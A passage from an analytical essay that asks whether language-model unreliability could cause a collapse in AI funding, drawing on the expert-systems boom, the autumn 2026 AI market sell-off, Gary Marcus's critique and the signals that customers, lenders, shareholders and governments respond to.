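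Sanders adds that NANDA develops infrastructure for AI agents, which gives it a reason to find existing tools inadequate. The finding may still be true, but the sample is too weak to support 95% or any other precise figure. It is safer to conclude that in early 2025 many companies could not show that custom AI tools had raised their profits.

Unreliability may not have been the main reason. The report blames a "learning gap", meaning that the tools did not remember what users told them or adapt to how a company worked. Expert systems had the same weakness, but it is easier to fix in a tool built on a language model, because a program can store a user's corrections and add them to the model's input later.

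### Forty per cent cancelled by 2027

In June 2025, the technology advisory firm Gartner (2025) predicted that companies would cancel over 40% of their AI agent projects by the end of 2027 because of rising costs, unclear value and poor control of risks. In the formula, these correspond roughly to a high *c*, a low *V* and a high *L*. Only the last is directly about errors, though checking for errors is often part of the cost.

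In a January 2025 poll included in Gartner's announcement, 19% of 3,412 webinar attendees said their organizations had invested significantly in agents, and 42% said theirs had invested cautiously. The poll measured interest but not how many projects would end, so the 40% forecast rests on the judgement of Gartner's analysts. They wrote that most projects were early experiments driven by hype, and that the models of the time could not pursue complicated business goals on their own. Agents have since become much more capable, which could save some projects, and the forecast's deadline is still a year away.

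Cancelling 40% of projects would not be unusual by historical standards. Over two and a half years, it amounts to losing about 18% a year, close to the loss rate for the expert systems that Gill traced. Experiments ought to end more often than working systems do. Gartner also forecast that a third of business software would include agents by 2028, up from less than 1% in 2024. A company that cancels one agent project may well spend the money on another.

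Figures for total spending need as much care as figures for failure. Menlo Ventures, which publishes estimates of what companies spend on generative AI, is a venture capital firm that owns part of Anthropic, so it profits if spending looks strong. Surveys of buyers avoid that conflict. In October 2025, Gartner (2025) published a survey of people who manage marketing technology, 81% of whom were trying out agents or already using them. Among this group, 45% thought that vendors' agents had not performed as promised, while 89% expected their own agent projects to bring significant benefits. At least a third therefore held both opinions, so their disappointment had not made them give up on agents.

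## Forecasting how investors will respond to unreliable language models

Most companies that were disappointed with AI agents in 2025 kept trying them, but the investors who pay for AI development may be less patient. Two people who knew the 1980s AI industry well described what might happen to its funding, and each was roughly half right.

### Two forecasts from the last boom

Drew McDermott described his worst case at a 1984 panel called "The Dark Ages of AI". The panel opened with a warning about "deep unease" among experienced researchers, who worried that expectations were too high. A History of AI's *Someone Said This Would Happen* quotes the warning and claims that events then followed McDermott's scenario almost exactly.

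McDermott's scenario, set five years ahead, only partly came true. By the end of 1989 DARPA had given up on its self-driving vehicle, LMI had gone bankrupt and Xerox had closed its AI spin-off. But IntelliCorp made a profit that year, Japan was still paying for the Fifth Generation project, and federal spending on AI research in 1988 was more than twice its 1984 level. The panel was right that promises had outrun results, but the scenario did not include the cheaper workstations that ruined Lisp machine makers or the cost of keeping rules up to date.

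Paul Harmon had much better data when he wrote in January 1990 that "the AI winter is over". In the same issue of his Cutter Information Corp. newsletter, he marked his 11 predictions for 1989 and counted eight right, one mostly right and two wrong. Most concerned which products would do well. He was worse at predicting how much vendors would sell. He had expected 1989 sales of 7,000 mid-sized tools, 400 mainframe tools and 1,100 Lisp-based tools, but by his own later estimates sales fell short by 36%, 41% and 12% respectively.

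Harmon was too optimistic about the 1990s in the same way. He expected the surviving vendors to prosper, with 1991 and 1992 even better than 1990. Companies did keep using expert systems, but the $250 million market that the National Research Council reports for 1997 was less than twice Harmon's projection for 1990. The mainframe vendors he had favoured also declined. He saw that the remaining customers were satisfied but did not foresee how few new ones would join them. Someone who talks mainly to satisfied users of language models today could make the same mistake.

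### Senator's three endings

Senator compares the expert systems boom with the current one and describes three ways a boom can end:

- *Disillusionment*: the technology falls short of inflated expectations, companies shut down pilots, and research funding dries up. Senator thinks expert systems ended this way.
- *Realism*: enthusiasm declines slowly until people understand what the technology can do and use it as one part of larger systems.
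- *Explosion*: the technology meets or exceeds expectations and transforms the world, as the internet did.

Senator hopes for a slow decline in enthusiasm and thinks it the likeliest outcome, but gives no probabilities.

These endings can overlap, so a correct forecast of what a technology will achieve is not enough to predict what its investors will earn. The internet transformed the world, yet the Nasdaq index, made up mainly of technology shares, lost more than three quarters of its value between 2000 and 2002. Expert systems disappointed investors, but Senator notes that Oracle and other database companies later built rule processing into their products.

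Senator also deliberately leaves aside whether developers will solve hallucination. The paper is therefore useful for understanding how booms end, but it can't show whether unreliability would end this one.

### How far the comparison holds

| | Expert systems in the 1980s | Language models now |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | Around $400 million a year for the whole AI industry | $17 billion in one quarter for Anthropic alone |
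| Users | Several thousand systems in use by 1990 | 78% of organizations use AI for at least one function |
| Improvement | People added rules by hand | The length of task that the best models can finish doubles in about 3.6 months |
| Debt | Vendors mostly sold shares | Debt pays for about a third of AI capital spending |
| Funders | Research agencies, venture capital firms and some large companies | Some of the richest companies in the world |

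Anthropic had revenue of $17 billion in three months, according to a securities filing that Fortune reported in November 2026. At that rate, its annual revenue would be $68 billion, more than 60 times the AI industry's 1990 revenue, adjusted for inflation. Many early buyers of expert systems were only experimenting. That seems much less likely of customers who spend this much, though some may still be experimenting.

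Fast improvement in language models gives investors a reason to be patient that they lacked in the 1980s. A company that disliked its expert system in 1987 had little reason to expect a much better one in 1988. But improvement also raises expectations, so a pause could disappoint investors even if the models remained as useful as before.

Debt makes waiting more expensive. Suppose a company borrows $1 billion at 15% to build a data centre, and customers arrive two years late because the models still make too many mistakes. The company owes $300 million in interest before it has earned anything. Alphabet could wait for Waymo because it paid out of its own profits, but a company with this debt might go bankrupt during the same delay.

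Senator puts investment in expert systems at about $1 billion in 1985 and corporate investment in AI at more than $252 billion in 2024. The companies behind much of the 2024 spending can survive large losses, unlike LMI. But so few companies account for so much of it that the total would fall sharply if two or three of them decided to spend less.

The differences in revenue and improvement make a repeat of the expert system vendors' collapse less likely. However, debt raises the chance that funding will collapse because lenders withdraw before anyone knows whether the technology would have been profitable.

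### What fell in autumn 2026

AI shares and AI lending both fell in the autumn of 2026, which offers a chance to test these ideas on current events.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| September | Companies sell $23 billion of AI-related debt, down from $113 billion in June |
| 6 October | Nvidia's share price reaches a record |
| Mid-October | Bonds of CoreWeave, which rents out AI chips, yield more than 15% |
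| 5 November | The Nasdaq 100 companies lose $2.5 trillion in value, two days after the US midterm elections |
| Mid-November | Jensen Huang resigns as chief executive of Nvidia |
| 19 November | Anthropic's shares begin trading |
| 23 November | Nvidia reinstates Huang |
| 4 December | AI shares fall again |

The Financial Times debt figures cited in *Banks are pulling back as AI's massive debt pile disconnects* (Mills, 2026) show a fall of 80%, but one or two very large bond sales can distort a single month's figures.

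At its lowest, the S&P 500 index of large American companies was more than 11% below its October record, and Nvidia had lost almost half its value. By 1 December, the index was within 5.3% of its record and Nvidia was about 34% below its own, according to the Associated Press's *Nvidia, other AI stocks rise and help Wall Street recover* (2026). On 4 December, Nvidia fell 8.1% in late trading. The Associated Press's *Drops for Nvidia and other AI stocks erase Wall Street's gain* (2026) links part of that day's fall to a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI was behind its internal revenue targets for the fourth quarter.

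This is not yet a funding collapse, because nobody can tell after three months whether a withdrawal will last. Lending to neoclouds, the companies that rent out AI computing power, comes closest to a collapse.

Bank of America's November survey of fund managers gives the clearest statement of what investors thought. It covered 169 investors who manage $461 billion. *Investors slashed tech exposure allocations by most since 2006* (John, 2026), a Reuters report, gives these results:

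- The share of managers holding more technology stock than usual exceeded the share holding less by 12 percentage points, down from 37 a month earlier.
- A record 38% thought companies were investing too much.
- 52% expected at least one hyperscaler to announce a cut in capital spending within six months. Hyperscalers are the companies with the largest data centres, such as Google and Microsoft.
- Only 3% predicted a recession.

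In the same survey, 16% of fund managers wanted companies to spend more, the lowest share since May 2020, according to *Fund Managers Cut Their Tech Overweight by the Most Since 2006* (2026). The managers had become much more cautious about AI, but on balance they still held more technology stock than usual.

### Errors, costs or credit

None of those results mentions errors. Lenders who pulled back mostly cited their own exposure. Reuters' *Banks, investors grow wary of AI debt, spooked by market selloff* (2026) reports that some banks had become reluctant to finance AI projects even with guarantees from companies such as Google. Chris Poggi, a lawyer who works on such deals, said that lenders' books were full. At JPMorgan Chase, the category of loans that includes data centres had grown from 8% to 12% of commercial property lending in three years. A bank that has reached its limit would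 refuse to finance another data centre even if the models running there were completely reliable.

Two other triggers had even less to do with the models. The Democrats' victory in the midterm elections led investors to expect stricter oversight of data centres. Huang resigned after reports about personal conduct, according to International Business Times' *Nvidia Reinstates Jensen Huang as CEO After Brief Exit* (2026), and questions also arose about whether Nvidia's chips had reached China. His departure mattered to the whole industry because Nvidia had financed many of its customers. Associated Press counts his return among the main causes of the late-November recovery, though language models had not become noticeably more reliable by then.

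Unreliability may still have contributed indirectly. According to the Associated Press, investors mainly worried that AI would not bring enough profit and productivity to justify its cost. Errors reduce both profit and productivity. The insurer from the previous section could pay up to $10 a claim for a model that was always right, but only $3 for one that was right 90% of the time, because it would also have to cover the cost of checking and of the remaining errors. So an investor who sees low prices and slow sales might be reacting to errors without knowing it.

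But sales can also be slow when models work well. Mills quotes Ioannis Antonoglou, co-founder of the AI developer Reflection AI, who thinks businesses may need one or two decades to redesign their work around AI. The article also reports that customers are saving money by switching to models that need less computing power. That would hurt data centre owners much as Sun's cheaper workstations hurt Symbolics.

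The order of events is more informative. If errors had caused investors to retreat, customers should have cut spending first, and lenders and shareholders should have reacted to the lower revenue. Instead, debt sales had already fallen by September, while Anthropic's revenue was still growing by nearly 50% a quarter. The report about OpenAI, the first prominent sign of weak sales, came in December. This suggests that cost and credit mattered more than reliability, but it is not conclusive because investors can anticipate a loss of customers.

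### Marcus's reading

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of language models, thinks the retreat confirms a warning he first gave in August 2023. Marcus (2026), in *The great Generative AI unraveling*, argues as follows:

1. AI companies use similar methods and similar data, so none can keep a technical lead.
2. They therefore have to compete on price, while training and running models stays expensive.
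3. Language models are unreliable, which helps explain why many studies find no return on them.
4. The industry depended on Nvidia's financing, which a new chief executive would probably reduce.

He concluded on 13 November that the falling share prices looked like a bubble popping. Nvidia was down 29% over six months, Oracle 35% and CoreWeave 54%.

Only the third step depends on reliability, and the evidence for it is weak. A study that finds no return doesn't show that errors were the reason, and the evidence in the best-known study, from MIT NANDA, doesn't support its headline figure. The argument for the first two steps is stronger. They would cause trouble even if the models were perfect, because several companies selling them would still have to undercut one another's prices. According to Fortune, Anthropic made an operating loss of $567 million in the third quarter, which the company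 blamed mainly on expensive short-term computing contracts.

For the fourth step, Marcus wrote in *Game over, man?* (2026) on 16 November that Nvidia was unlikely to keep financing the industry after its change of leadership. A week later, Nvidia reinstated Huang, five days after its chair had ruled out his return (Martin, 2026, *Nvidia’s Board Reinstates Jensen Huang As CEO In Surprise Move*). Huang may still lend less than he used to, but the leadership change on which Marcus based this step lasted less than two weeks.

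Anthropic's share offering is the main evidence against Marcus. It raised a record $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). The shares closed 17% above the offer price on a day when American share indexes were at seven-month lows, according to Stan's *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price* (2026). Investors who had lost faith in language models because of their errors would probably not have paid that much for a company that sells little else. CoreWeave doesn't make the models, yet it lost more than half its value in six months. This again suggests that debt was the larger worry.

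The offering also supports Marcus in one respect. By his account, Anthropic had hoped for a valuation of $2 trillion and would now be lucky to get $1.5 trillion. It ended its first day of trading at $1.3 trillion (Bhuiyan, 2026, *Anthropic closes first day of public trading at $1.3tn valuation*), and would have been worth about $1.1 trillion without that day's 17% rise. Investors were therefore willing to buy a great deal of AI stock, but at a much lower price than sellers had expected a few weeks earlier.

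Marcus admits that high valuations lasted far longer than he expected. His 2023 warning gave no date, which makes its accuracy hard to judge. A prediction that prices will eventually fall comes true for almost any share, and an investor who acted on it three years early could have missed most of the gains.

### What seven cases say about the odds

Seven collapses are too few to give precise odds. Suppose that one of them, the retreat from driverless cars, happened mainly because of unreliability. A standard way to estimate the share of future collapses with the same main cause is to start with a uniform prior, which treats every share from 0% to 100% as equally likely. After one case in seven, the estimate is (1 + 1)/(7 + 2), or 22%, with a 95% chance that the true share lies between 3% and 53%.

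The result also depends on how one classifies the cases. Machine translation could count as a reliability failure, since correcting its errors cost too much. Expert systems could too, if they became unreliable because their rules were neglected.

| Collapses led by unreliability | Estimated share | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| 0 of 7 | 11% | 0–37% |
| 1 of 7 | 22% | 3–53% |
| 2 of 7 | 33% | 9–65% |
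| 3 of 7 | 44% | 16–76% |

Even these ranges are too narrow, because the calculation assumes that the seven cases are independent and that the next one will resemble them. The cases are not independent, and no earlier AI product had nearly as much revenue as today's language models.

The 22% is the chance that unreliability would be the main cause of a funding collapse if one happened, not the chance of a collapse. If a collapse in the next five years had a probability of 10%, the chance of one caused mainly by unreliability would be about 2%. At 50%, it would be about 11%. A forecaster can't use the seven cases to choose between 10% and 50%, because they leave out the technologies that kept their funding.

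Investors would not necessarily leave if language models stayed unreliable. Dictation software, for example, made frequent errors for years and still found buyers. It is more useful to ask how each group of funders would respond than to treat investors as a whole, because the groups lose money in different ways.

### Customers

If error rates stay near current levels, most customers will probably limit their use of language models to work that someone checks anyway. Total spending could still grow, because a company that cancels an unsupervised agent may buy more coding assistants. Spending would probably fall only if checking became too expensive across many kinds of work at once.

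Wells Stringham, a consultant who helps mid-sized companies use AI, already recommends such a change. In *Investor skepticism won't end the AI era. It will fix it* (2026), he advises companies to stop buying chat licences without a plan and start with tasks such as sorting documents and testing software. He earns his living from such projects, so his optimism about them deserves some caution. But his advice is consistent with how companies used machine translation after 1966, when the surviving systems did narrow jobs or produced rough drafts.

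Renewals are a better sign of unreliability than revenue, which can grow even as customers leave. Suppose a vendor has 100 customers who each pay $1 million a year. If 20 leave and the other 80 spend 50% more, revenue rises from $100 million to $120 million. A fall in renewals would point to unreliability only if the customers who left blamed errors, rather than moving to a cheaper model.

Another indicator is the cost of checking. The insurer in the earlier example gained $2 a claim when checking cost $2, so it would break even if checking cost $4. If models learned to flag doubtful answers, employees could check fewer answers and the cost would fall. If companies report that employees spend as long checking as they once spent doing the work, cancellations will probably follow.

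Insurance terms could show companies the cost of rare errors, which pilots tend to miss. If a model makes one $300,000 mistake in every 20,000 decisions, an underwriter would have to charge at least $15 a decision to cover such mistakes. It would be a bad sign for agents that work alone if insurers widely refused to cover AI errors at any price. Falling premiums would be good evidence that reliability had improved, because underwriters lose money when they underestimate risk.

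### Lenders

Lenders are likely to leave before shareholders if models stay unreliable, because lenders don't share in the profits if the models improve. Suppose a lender can put $100 into government bonds and get back $105 in a year, or lend it to a neocloud and get back $115 if the neocloud pays and $40 if it defaults. The loan has a higher expected return than the bonds only if the chance of default is below about 13%. A shareholder could accept a much higher chance of failure if the shares might triple.

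Lenders will react if customers end contracts for computing power, but not necessarily to models' errors themselves. Reuters reports that lenders are already studying the conditions under which large customers could end these contracts. If models stay unreliable but those customers keep paying, lenders will probably continue to finance hyperscalers but charge neoclouds much more or refuse to lend to them. Mills cites a Gartner forecast that over 80% of neoclouds will stop operating independently by 2030, which could happen whether or not models improve.

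Bond spreads, the extra interest companies pay compared with the government, show how worried lenders are. By early November 2026, the spread on hyperscalers' ten-year bonds had widened by about 0.5 percentage points that year, compared with 0.2 for strong industrial companies outside AI. Goldman Sachs expects hyperscalers to borrow $420 billion in 2027. The 0.3-point difference would add about $1.3 billion a year to the interest on that sum, which they can easily afford. A gap of several points would mean that lenders had begun to doubt the hyperscalers themselves.

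Even a large cut in lending would not end AI capital spending. If debt pays for a third of it, halving that lending would cut the total by a sixth, assuming nobody replaced the money. Smaller borrowers would bear most of the reduction.

### Shareholders

Shareholders are the most likely to react strongly to a small change in the evidence, because AI share prices depend on expected growth. Anthropic's revenue grew by about 47% in the third quarter. At that rate, its quarterly revenue would rise from $17 billion to about $79 billion in a year. If growth slowed to 20% a quarter, it would reach about $35 billion. Revenue would still have doubled, but it would be less than half of what an optimistic shareholder had expected. The share price could therefore fall a long way even if no customers left.

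Any fall in AI shares will probably come well before anyone can tell whether unreliability caused it, so share prices alone are a poor sign of unreliability. If models stay unreliable, profits will most likely take longer to arrive. Investors who need high returns within a few years would sell first, as with driverless cars, while companies with large profits from other businesses could keep investing.

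Capital spending plans are more informative than prices. By about the middle of May 2027, it will be clear whether the fund managers were right to expect a hyperscaler to cut its spending. The reason for a cut will matter as much as its size. A company that spends less because its customers need less computing power for each task has a different problem from one whose customers have stopped using its agents. If a company's share price rises after it announces a cut, shareholders probably thought it had been spending too much.

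OpenAI's reported shortfall may have occurred because its internal targets were too ambitious, like the 1986 forecasts for expert systems, or because customers moved to Anthropic. The shortfall would be evidence of a reliability problem only if customers were leaving several developers at once and saying that the models' errors cost them too much.

### Governments

Frequent small errors in language models will probably not lead governments to stop funding AI. Research agencies have often kept funding unreliable technology when they thought it had scientific or military value, and ALPAC recommended more basic research on language even as it criticized machine translation. An agency that decided language models were too unreliable might well spend more on alternatives, which would hurt today's developers but not AI as a whole.

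A single serious accident is a greater danger to funding. Senator warns that if companies deploy language models without understanding the risks, a disaster could bring broad regulation and dry up funding for both research and applications. California's treatment of driverless cars suggests that the response would be narrower, at least at first. The state suspended Cruise's permits and later barred Waymo from freeways, but it did not ban all driverless cars. After an accident with a language model, the response would probably depend on whether officials could identify one company or one use to restrict. That would be harder if hundreds of businesses relied on the same model.

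The signs to watch are suspended permits, new rules on who pays for an agent's mistakes, and the accuracy that agencies require when they buy AI systems. A rule that made developers, rather than customers, pay for errors could lower developers' share prices but make customers more willing to buy. Restrictions on building data centres are weak evidence about reliability, because officials can impose them over electricity prices or water use however well the models work.
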